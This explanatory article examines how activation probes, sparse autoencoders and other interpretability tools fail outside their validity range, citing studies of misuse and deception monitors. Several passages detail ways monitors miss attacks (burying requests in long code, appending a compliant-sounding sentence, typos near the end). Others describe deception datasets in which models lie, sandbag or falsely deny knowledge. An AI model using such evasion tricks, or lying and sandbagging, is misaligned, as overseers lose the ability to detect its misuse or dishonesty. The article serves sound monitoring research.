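# Can interpretability tools detect when they are used outside their validity range?

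## What it means for an interpretability tool to be outside its validity range

Researchers use interpretability tools to study what a neural network, usually a large language model, computes between its input and its output. Developers also use some of these tools as monitors, which automatically score a running model and can raise an alarm. Each tool was fitted or checked on a limited set of texts run through a particular model, but people then apply it to other texts and sometimes to another model. The *validity range* of a tool is the set of inputs, model versions and conditions for which someone has shown that it gives correct answers. Outside that range the tool still gives an answer, usually in the same format and with the same apparent confidence, but the answer may be wrong.

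Using a tool outside its validity range is a practical worry. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes tools that detect attempts to misuse Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks, and it lists robustness to changed inputs among the problems that remain difficult. Ideally, some statistic of the model's internal state would show when a tool has left the conditions in which it works.

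### Four kinds of tool and what they rest on

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an activation as the vector at one layer and one token position. The model's internal state consists of these activations, and the same sentence produces different activations in different models.

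A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one property from activations, for example whether a request is harmful. In its simplest form it computes a score

$$s(x) = w^\top z(x) + b,$$

where $z(x)$ is the rescaled activation for input $x$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained somewhat more elaborate probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could do serious harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o invented the training prompts, and the activations came from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The team then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical dialogues, with labels that GPT-4o supplied and people spot-checked. So the validity range here is wider than the training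 data, because it takes in whatever the tests covered. It is still one layer of one model, a handful of datasets and GPT-4o's idea of high stakes.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes an activation $a$ apart. It computes a list of feature strengths $f(a)$, nearly all of them zero, and adds up the matching feature directions to get an approximation $\hat{a}$ of the original:

$$f(a) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(a) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

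The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero, and training penalises both the error $\|a-\hat{a}\|^2$ and the number of active features. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, each for one site in one layer. Nearly all of them learned from text like the models' pretraining data, and most of the evaluations used the same kind of text. The blog post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that an SAE trained on web text could not express a small chat model's "refusal direction", the direction in activation space linked to declining a request, in a few interpretable features. An SAE trained on chat data did better.

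An SAE is also not much use until people label its features, which they do by reading the inputs that activate each feature most strongly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why a label may not hold on other data. A feature can match a human concept exactly on the available data, while the region of activation space where it activates also covers large areas that contained no data. So an SAE has two validity ranges, one for the reconstruction and one (probably narrower) for the labels.

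An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain language. The user inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt and asks, for example, what goal the other model is pursuing. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting nearby text. The activations came from three depths of an ordinary chat model. The team then deliberately went outside these training conditions, using the oracles on fine-tuned versions of that model, which had played no part in the training, to uncover information hidden in them. Because a user can ask an oracle anything, it is hard even to specify where its validity range ends.

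*Causal interventions* change an activation to see how the output changes. The best-known is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate with two landmarks in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. Plain patching involves no training, so its validity range depends entirely on the prompts on which somebody tried it. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that a patching result is not evidence of how the model behaves on other kinds of prompt.

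### Ways of leaving the range

The most familiar way for a tool to leave its validity range is to receive a new kind of input. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the standard definition of *covariate shift*: the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that $y$ is the correct label for input $x$, stays the same. Moving a tool from prompts invented by GPT-4o to real medical conversations is roughly a covariate shift. A more severe case is an input for which none of the tool's possible answers is correct. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that can only answer "ape" or "bear" and receives a photograph of a house number.

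The relation between input and label can also change, which statisticians call *concept shift*:

$$P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x), \qquad P_{\text{old}}(x) = P_{\text{new}}(x).$$

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes how certain cloudy patterns in chest X-rays meant bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might mean COVID-19 afterwards. If only the meaning of the patterns changes, the distribution of inputs and activations stays the same, so detecting the shift requires new labels.

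Real cases usually combine a change in the inputs with a change in how activations relate to the property being measured. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. Linear probes did well when trained and tested on the same dataset but much worse when tested on other datasets. The activations therefore still carried information about correctness, and the team interprets the drop to mean that the relation between activations and correctness differs between datasets. The inputs differ too, so there is at least a shift that activation statistics could detect.

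A tool can be outside its validity range because the model has changed, even if the inputs have not. This can happen when a developer updates the model but keeps using a probe fitted to the old version. Shire and Kim (2026) studied this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* by freezing probes and their thresholds and replacing the underlying model. The model and the inputs can also change together. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes how a team might develop a monitor on a model and dataset it can access, then apply it to a different model running on private data.

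Finally, the tool itself can produce an activation that the model would never produce. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Patching the first coordinate of an activation at $(r, 0)$ into one at $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use this construction to show that, for nearly any shape of natural distribution, patching coordinates often enough produces activations outside it. They also found that three popular methods produce such activations. Some are harmless because later layers ignore the difference. Others switch on pathways that the model does not normally use, so the mechanism found in the experiment plays no part in the model's ordinary operation.

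### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Even if a detector could reliably identify cases unlike the training data, it would not show whether the tool is wrong on a given case.

The research literature has long kept them close together. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, presented them as two related problems and proposed the same simple confidence score for both. (Out-of-distribution, or OOD, means drawn from a different source than the data on which a tool was trained or calibrated.) Jaeger and colleagues objected to what came later: many papers gave the detection of errors as their purpose and then tested only whether their method could spot foreign data. The target they should have used is the failure label

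$$y_f = \mathbb{1}[\,y \neq \hat{y}\,],$$

which is 1 when the tool's answer $\hat{y}$ differs from the correct answer $y$. An "outlier" label does not contain $\hat{y}$ at all. Under the outlier test, a detector gains credit for discarding an ape of an unknown breed that the classifier recognised correctly. It also gains credit for keeping an ordinary bear that the classifier took for an ape.

Detectors measure even unfamiliarity only indirectly, typically by how far an activation lies from earlier activations. This method can fail. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for dogs were close to those for cats, and a distance-based detector did barely better than chance. The example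 applies only partly to language models. A model trained on a vast range of text has learned far more distinctions than a three-class image network, so its activations are more likely to differ when an input is new. But most of those distinctions will have no bearing on whether a particular probe is right.

All four combinations occur:

| | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar case** | A harmless prompt from the same dataset as the training prompts, which the probe lets through. Shire and Kim set their threshold so that about 99% of harmless prompts pass. | A harmful prompt from that same dataset, which the probe also lets through. |
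| **Unfamiliar case** | A real high-stakes medical conversation that scores above low-stakes ones, on a probe trained only on invented prompts (McKenzie and colleagues). | A sentence containing a negation, on a probe that does not generalise to negated text (an earlier finding that Stacey and colleagues recount). |

A tool can often be wrong even on familiar data. Before any update, Shire and Kim's probes caught only 37% to 42% of the harmful prompts in the Aegis 2.0 dataset and 70% to 83% of those in WildGuardMix. These prompts came from the same source as the training data, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar data would have flagged none of the misses.

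When a tool is right about an unfamiliar input, a warning may lead users to discard a correct verdict. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a frozen probe that detects when a model mixes up which items in a prompt belong together. The probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models under each of three changes, such as unseen vocabulary, and on five of the six when two changes were combined. A rule that rejected all unfamiliar inputs would have discarded those verdicts. Unfamiliarity is evidence of error, but measuring the strength of that evidence requires experiments that record both unfamiliarity and error. Such experiments are still uncommon, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that current metrics largely treat the two separately.

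### The basic measures

The most common measure of a detector is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5. A positive case may be a harmful prompt, a case from a foreign dataset or a case where the tool is wrong, depending on what the detector is meant to find. A high AUROC on one of these does not imply a high AUROC on another.

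A monitor in use also needs a threshold for flagging cases. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags, and *recall* is the share of harmful cases it flags. To measure recall at a 1% false positive rate, evaluators raise the threshold until the monitor flags only 10 of 1,000 harmless cases, then count how many harmful cases it still flags. If it flags 43 of 100, recall is 43%, which is what McKenzie and colleagues report for their best probe. Limits this strict are needed because even at 1%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

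A probe has *calibrated confidence* if the probabilities it assigns match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If it gives 200 prompts a probability of 0.8 of being harmful, about 160 of them should be harmful; if only 120 are, the probe is overconfident. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) distinguishes calibration from the ability to identify individual errors. For example, a probe that assigns 0.5 to every prompt in a half-harmful collection is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

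A high AUROC says little about any one threshold, for two reasons. AUROC is an average of recall over every possible false positive rate $u$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{recall}(u)\,du.$$

False positive rates from 0 to 1%, where a monitor may have to operate, contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that caught nothing at rates up to 1% and everything above that would still have an AUROC of 0.99. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested a probe for false claims by AI agents on 37 runs that contained such claims and 295 that did not. Its AUROC was 0.979, but its recall changed sharply with the threshold, from 18.9% at a 1% false positive rate to 56.8% at 2% and 100% at 5%. These figures are rough because only 37 runs contained false claims. The false positive rates are also per turn of the conversation while recall is per run, so 5% of turns does not mean 5%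 of runs.

The other reason is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the example above, a threshold of 0.75 flags one harmful prompt and nothing else. Adding 0.1 to all five scores leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged, but the harmless prompt at 0.7 rises to 0.8 and is flagged. Shire and Kim measured a large effect of this kind when they replaced the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model, with the instruction-tuned version and kept the probe frozen. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. A threshold set on held-out examples can be trusted to keep its false positive rate only while new cases are exchangeable with those examples, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their joint distribution. Replacing the model breaks that condition even if every prompt stays the same.

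## How probes fail on unfamiliar inputs, and why their own confidence does not show it

Most probes output a probability, but the algebra of a linear probe gives no reason to expect unfamiliar inputs to pull that probability towards 0.5. If they did, users could distrust middling scores and would need no separate detector.

### What the formula ignores

A linear probe turns its score into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1:

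$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

Here $x$ stands for the rescaled activation itself, and $w$ and $b$ are as before. Suppose an unfamiliar input moves the activation by a vector $v$ at right angles to $w$. Then $w \cdot v = 0$, and

$$w \cdot (x + v) + b = w \cdot x + b.$$

The probability stays the same however long $v$ is. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 coordinates, so it can move any distance in 4,095 independent directions without changing the probe's output.

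The remaining direction is $w$ itself. Moving the activation a distance $t$ along it gives

$$p\!\left(x + t\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right) = \sigma\big(w \cdot x + b + t\,\|w\|\big),$$

which approaches 1 as $t$ grows, or 0 if the movement is in the opposite direction. So an activation far from anything in the training data can receive near-total confidence because it is far away.

Suppose a probe on two-dimensional activations has $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$. The harmful training prompts lie around $(2, 0)$ and get a probability of being harmful of about 0.88, while the harmless ones lie around $(-2, 0)$ and get about 0.12. Two new activations, at $(2, 500)$ and $(20, 0)$, are both far from the training data. The first also gets 0.88, the same as a typical harmful prompt, and the second gets 0.999999998.

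More complex probes don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* defines one type that passes each activation through several layers, which replace negative values with zero and add no constants. Multiplying every activation by ten therefore multiplies the raw score by ten and moves the probability towards 0 or 1, as it does for a linear probe.

The score still gives some evidence that inputs are unfamiliar if it falls well outside the range seen in training, or if the distribution of scores over thousands of inputs suddenly changes. A probability near 0.5 means only that the activation is close to the boundary between the classes, which is also true of familiar but ambiguous inputs. To detect movement at right angles to $w$, a method has to use the rest of the activation, as Mahalanobis distance does (the distance from the mean of the training activations,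 in units of their spread).

### Long inputs

How much this matters depends on how often probes fail on new inputs. Researchers measured this for the Gemini probes by moving from short prompts to very long ones, a change that any deployed monitor will meet. The probes used activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the attacks in their training data were shorter than 10,000 tokens. For the long test prompts, which ran up to about a million tokens, the researchers put harmful requests before, after or in the middle of large amounts of program code.

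A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, went from 9.98% to 87.88%. Simple arithmetic explains the linear result. If $m$ of $n$ tokens belong to the attack and have an average score of $s_h$, while the rest average $s_0$, the overall score is

$$s_0 + \frac{m}{n}(s_h - s_0).$$

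When a probe averages its scores across all tokens, a 100-token attack contributes a tenth of the average in a 1,000-token prompt, but only about 0.01% in a 900,000-token prompt. The longer prompt's score is practically that of the surrounding code. If the probe is confident that this code is harmless, it will be just as confident when the code contains an attack. A system that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger model would let the attack through.

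Taking the highest token score instead of the average creates the opposite problem, false alarms on long prompts. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One Gemini probe that used the maximum score missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts.

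The team's chosen design averages the probe's scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long prompts. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did slightly better but took 22 times the resources to train. The windowed design did worse on other changes in the input, missing 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

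All of these error rates use one fixed threshold, which the team chose on short prompts. They don't show whether the failing probes still scored long attacks higher than harmless long prompts. If the probes did, a separate threshold for long inputs might have reduced the errors.

### Datasets left out of training

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran a broader test in *Latent Undertow*. They collected 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets and trained five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious messages from benign ones. Each time, they trained on 28 datasets and tested on the remaining one. When training and test messages came from the same datasets, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. On held-out datasets, it averaged 0.814 and the best architecture averaged 0.918. These held-out averages cover only seven datasets, because the other 22 each contain a single class, which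 leaves AUROC undefined.

Accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell from above 99% to between 77.5% and 82.1% on average, and some results were much worse. On APIGen-MT, a dataset of 2,500 harmless conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, all five architectures flagged more than 97% of the conversations as malicious. One possible reason is that several of the malicious datasets contain attacks on tool-using assistants, so the probes may have learned to link tool use with malice. David and colleagues attribute the collapse to a drift in the scale of the scores. But because APIGen-MT contains only harmless examples, this result can't show whether the probes would still have ranked real attacks above harmless conversations.

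Their more general explanation is that the probes learned a mixture of malicious intent and the surface features of particular datasets. In 22 of the 29 datasets, every message has the same label, so a probe can often get the label right by recognising which dataset a message came from. A probe that relies on this shortcut would still score well when tested on a random sample of the same 29 datasets.

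### Lies of another kind

Probes for deception have a similar problem, because there are many ways to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that models produced in different situations. Probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. In 6 of the 30 combinations of training and test data, they did worse than chance, tending to rank honest answers above lies.

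Even a single probe can perform very differently across datasets. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, started with a probe trained by a widely used method. The model is given simple factual statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe is trained to tell the two apart. On ten deception datasets for Google's Gemma 2 9B, this probe's AUROC ranged from 0.984, in a game where the model was explicitly told to lie, to 0.374, on questions that pressured the model to misstate facts it knew. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception.

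One error suggests what the standard probe had picked up instead. A prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe responds when the model departs from its assigned role, which here called for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies classified the answer correctly.

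Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked more closely at where the missing information was. They trained a probe on role-play lies by Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets, two about concealed insider trading and one about deliberate underperformance. Then they took the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most and trained new probes within those directions, this time on the test datasets:

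| Test dataset | AUROC, trained on role-play | AUROC, trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The directions covered by the role-play data already contained the information needed to detect the new lies, but the original probe's weights $w$ made poor use of it. Restricting the probe to an average of 8 to 15 well-chosen directions, with weights still learned from role-play alone, closed most of the gap on the two harder datasets. Finding those directions required labelled examples from the test datasets, so this result is an upper limit on what better training could achieve. Still, an activation can differ from the training data in the way that matters for detecting lies, with little effect on the probe's score.

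### Verdicts that turn on the last few words

A probe can fail even when it isn't applied to a new dataset. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited tools that check whether a described case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Their own probe takes the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating examples, then measures how far the activation at a text's last token lies along that direction. Its AUROC averaged 0.952 over 20 regulatory domains.

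Adding one sentence in the style of a compliant text to the end of a case flipped the probe's verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had caught. A classifier based on word counts, which ignores word order, changed only 3.4% of its verdicts. Paraphrasing the text or putting a sentence with the opposite verdict at the beginning had almost no effect on the probe. The probe seems to depend heavily on the tone of the text just before the point where it reads the activation.

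The probe also makes almost no use of the rule. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every text and refitted the probe, its AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.952 originally. They then built a benchmark in which the rule is essential. In one item, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below \$1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below \$5,000. Applying them to a dormant account containing \$2,500 is a violation if the account is retail but not if it is institutional. A second version of the rule swaps the two limits, which reverses both answers. On 200 such sets, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.501, which is chance. The task is solvable, since an 8-billion-parameter language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets. The probe's original result was therefore valid for cases that sound like violations and are violations,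 a much narrower range than "compliance with the stated rule".

Typos can have a similar but milder effect. David and colleagues found that a typo rotates the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, while its length stays about the same. At constant length $R$, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ moves the activation by $2R\sin(\theta/2)$, or about $0.85R$ for 50°. Only the component of that movement along $w$ changes a linear probe's score. The disturbance falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens, so a probe that uses only the last token is most vulnerable to typos near the end of a message.

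When messages contained about three small errors each, mostly near the end, the AUROC of such a probe fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Probes that combined all the tokens lost at most half a percentage point on the same messages. Appending a fixed text of about 30 tokens, then training and applying the probe at the end of that text, reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

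### When the threshold fails but the ranking survives

These results mix two kinds of damage that call for different repairs. In the simplest form of scale drift, a new source of inputs stretches and shifts every score:

$$s' = a\,s + c, \qquad a > 0.$$

AUROC stays the same, but a threshold of $\tau$ on the new scores is equivalent to a threshold of $(\tau - c)/a$ on the old ones, so the probe may flag nearly everything or nearly nothing. Resetting the threshold fixes this, and the user needs only harmless examples from the new source to restore a chosen false positive rate. No threshold will help if the probe no longer ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones.

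The compliance probe shows scale drift clearly. Sadhu and colleagues fitted it in one regulatory domain and tested it in another, for all 380 ordered pairs of domains. The average AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But a threshold set to give 5% false positives in the first domain gave a median of 7% in the second, and at least 26% to 31% in the worst twentieth of pairs. After the team converted scores into calibrated probabilities, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency was 2.3 percentage points within a domain and 15.6 across domains, though the probabilities would have looked just as precise to users in both cases.

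In one Liars' Bench dataset, Llama-3.3-70B falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on honest and deceptive instructions at the model's middle layer, and it usually scored these lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.936). But at a threshold that flags 1% of responses to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. The same kind of probe at an earlier layer usually scored the lies below honest answers (AUROC 0.109), so lowering its threshold would have flagged mostly honest answers.

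Even the good ranking at the middle layer is somewhat suspect, because 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while most honest answers in the dataset are not. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only lies and honest denials with identical wording, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, not far above 0.733, the upper end of the range for random directions. A probe can rank well on a new dataset because the data happens to contain a helpful cue, and it may not rank well on the next one.

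Resetting the threshold is often not enough. David and colleagues chose a new threshold for each of the seven held-out datasets with both classes to give 1% false positives, but the linear probe's recall was still only 38.9%, compared with 97.4% on familiar data. Another architecture showed signs of both weaker ranking within datasets and scores that weren't comparable across them. Its average AUROC within each held-out dataset was 0.844, but this fell to 0.747 when they pooled the scores from all seven. The compliance probe also lost its ability to rank inputs when the change in data was large enough. Its AUROC was 0.55 when it was fitted only on compliance data and tested on general safety data, and 0.48 when the two were swapped.

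### Where probes carry over, and why

Other probes have worked well on unfamiliar inputs. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues were trained only on invented prompts but generalised to real conversations. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, using roughly a millionth of the compute. This is strong evidence that a probe can be useful outside its training data. However, it is mainly evidence that probes can rank inputs well, since the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes inputs at a 1% false positive rate.

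Deception probes do sometimes work on unfamiliar inputs. The probe that caught none of the 139 lies had an AUROC of 0.971 on a separate collection of 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers by the same model, with system prompts that were not in its training data. More varied training data also helped. Probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth, or 0.915 excluding the difficult knowledge denials. Training on about 3,300 of the model's own answers, roughly half of them lies, instead of the standard instruction pairs raised the average AUROC over five datasets from 0.778 to about 0.88.

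A probe's performance on new data may depend on whether the feature that separates the classes in training also separates them there. Variety in the training data can't explain the results alone, since David and colleagues trained on 28 datasets at a time and still saw large failures. In their 29-dataset corpus, a message's origin often predicted its label, which doesn't help on a dataset the probe has never seen. GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes training prompts for McKenzie and colleagues, so origin could not separate the classes there. The same explanation could also account for why the compliance probe had small losses across regulatory domains but collapsed on safety data, because descriptions of violations sound alike in many areas of regulation. None of these experiments varied this factor while holding everything else fixed, so the explanation remains a plausible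 reading of separate results.

More direct evidence comes from Natarajan and colleagues, who trained 2,000 deception probes with different instructions about lying, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the factual statements for only 2.5%, so adding more facts would have done little. Choosing the single probe that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC over the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797.

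That last figure is optimistic because users couldn't make that choice in advance without labelled examples. A fairer test used half of each dataset to choose among 16 probes and the other half to evaluate the choice. The chosen probe was the best on the second half in 45% of trials, compared with 6.25% for a random pick. Labelled examples from a new source, even too few to train a probe, can give some guidance about which probe to trust on that source.

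## Measuring how far an activation lies from the training data

To detect movement in directions that don't affect a linear probe's output, developers usually keep some record of the activations on which the probe worked and measure how far a new activation lies from them. Several methods exist for this, and they can give different results about which activations are far away.

### Mahalanobis distance

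The most common score needs only two things from the reference activations: their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation $z$ is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

If the coordinates vary independently, computing the Mahalanobis distance means dividing each coordinate's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

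Suppose the training activations have mean $(0,0)$ and variances of 9 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 3 and 0.5. A probe with $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0$ reads only the first coordinate. Three new activations arrive:

| Activation | Probe's probability | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 2)$ | 0.95 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| $(6, 0)$ | 0.998 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| $(3, 0.5)$ | 0.95 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

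The first activation has $d = \sqrt{9/9 + 4/0.25} = \sqrt{17}$. Nearly all of that comes from the second coordinate, which is four standard deviations from the mean and has no effect on the probe. The activation at $(6,0)$ is further from the mean in Euclidean distance but less unusual, because the training data vary a lot in that direction. The one at $(3,0.5)$ looks normal, but the probe may still misclassify it if the label's meaning has changed since training (concept shift).

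The distance has a simple interpretation if the reference activations follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. In $D$ dimensions, the log density at $z$ is

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}d(z)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| - \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The last two terms are the same for every activation, so a larger distance always means a lower density, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *How is BERT surprised?*. In two dimensions, the fraction of Gaussian data at a distance greater than $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2}$. This is 37% for $(3,0.5)$, 14% for $(6,0)$ and 0.02% for $(3,2)$.

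A distance of 4 would not be alarming in a real model, however, because the typical distance grows roughly as $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates. It would be about 64 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, fitted Gaussians to language-model activations and report typical distances of 50 to 100. Users therefore have to set the threshold from distances measured on held-out familiar examples.

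The method takes little compute. At 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 17 million entries. Users invert it once per model, and *TrustMix* (2026), a method for handling changed data, describes the compute this takes as negligible next to training. Scoring an activation then takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model to process one token.

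### Irrelevant directions and varying lengths

The squared distance is a sum with one term for each independent direction of variation. On familiar data each term averages 1, whether or not that direction helps distinguish new inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* that the unhelpful terms can obscure the difference between familiar and new inputs. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, as the familiar data and CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different classes, as the foreign data. The two differed clearly only in the 120 directions of greatest variance. The remaining directions added about the same amount to both, and the full distance separated them with an AUROC of 0.750.

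Their solution was to subtract a background distance. They computed the squared distance $d_k^2$ to the mean of each class $k$, using the covariance within classes, and the squared distance $d_0^2$ to the overall mean, using the covariance of all the data together:

$$\text{relative distance}(z) = \min_k \left[d_k^2(z) - d_0^2(z)\right].$$

The relative distance is equivalent to a likelihood ratio, which compares how well a single class explains the activation with how well the data as a whole do. Directions that don't distinguish the classes contribute about the same to both terms and cancel. This correction raised the AUROC to 0.811. It helped more on CLINC, a set of user requests, where it raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 with the language model BERT. After the team fine-tuned BERT on the task, the correction no longer helped, as the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance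 0.976.

For a probe with only two classes, the relative distance has a serious drawback. The overall covariance equals the covariance within classes plus a term for the gap between the two class means. Working through the subtraction leaves a quantity that depends on $z$ only through

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^\top \Sigma^{-1} z,$$

which is the score of a linear discriminant, one of the standard linear probes. So the relative distance adds nothing to that probe's own output. If the classes in the two-dimensional example differ only in the first coordinate, the contribution of 16 from the second coordinate cancels, and $(3,2)$ gets the same score as $(3,0)$. The plain distance is the better choice for detecting movement that a two-class probe ignores.

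Differences in activation length can also make these distances misleading. High-dimensional Gaussian data have nearly constant length, but Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that activation lengths vary widely in many image models. In one of these models, short activations had small distances whether or not the images were familiar. This also explains why detectors often miss plain black images, which tend to produce short activations. Dividing every activation by its length before fitting the Gaussian consistently improved detection across 44 models. However, the detector can then no longer flag an activation that is unusual only in its length, because points such as $(6,0)$ and $(3,0)$ both become $(1,0)$.

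### Distances to individual examples

A single mean and covariance describe the data poorly if familiar activations form separate clusters. A point halfway between two equal clusters is at the overall mean and has a distance of zero, even if no training example was anywhere near it. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by storing the training activations themselves:

$$r_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|,$$

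where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored activation. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to a few odd training examples.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to image networks, also after scaling activations to length 1. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector missed about 99% of unfamiliar images without the scaling and 38% with it.

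The main resource required is storage, since a million activations of 2,048 numbers each take up about 8 gigabytes. Searching the full ImageNet training set raised the time per image from about 7 to 10 milliseconds. Keeping only a random 1% of the training activations, and reducing $k$ in proportion, removed the delay and left detection almost unchanged.

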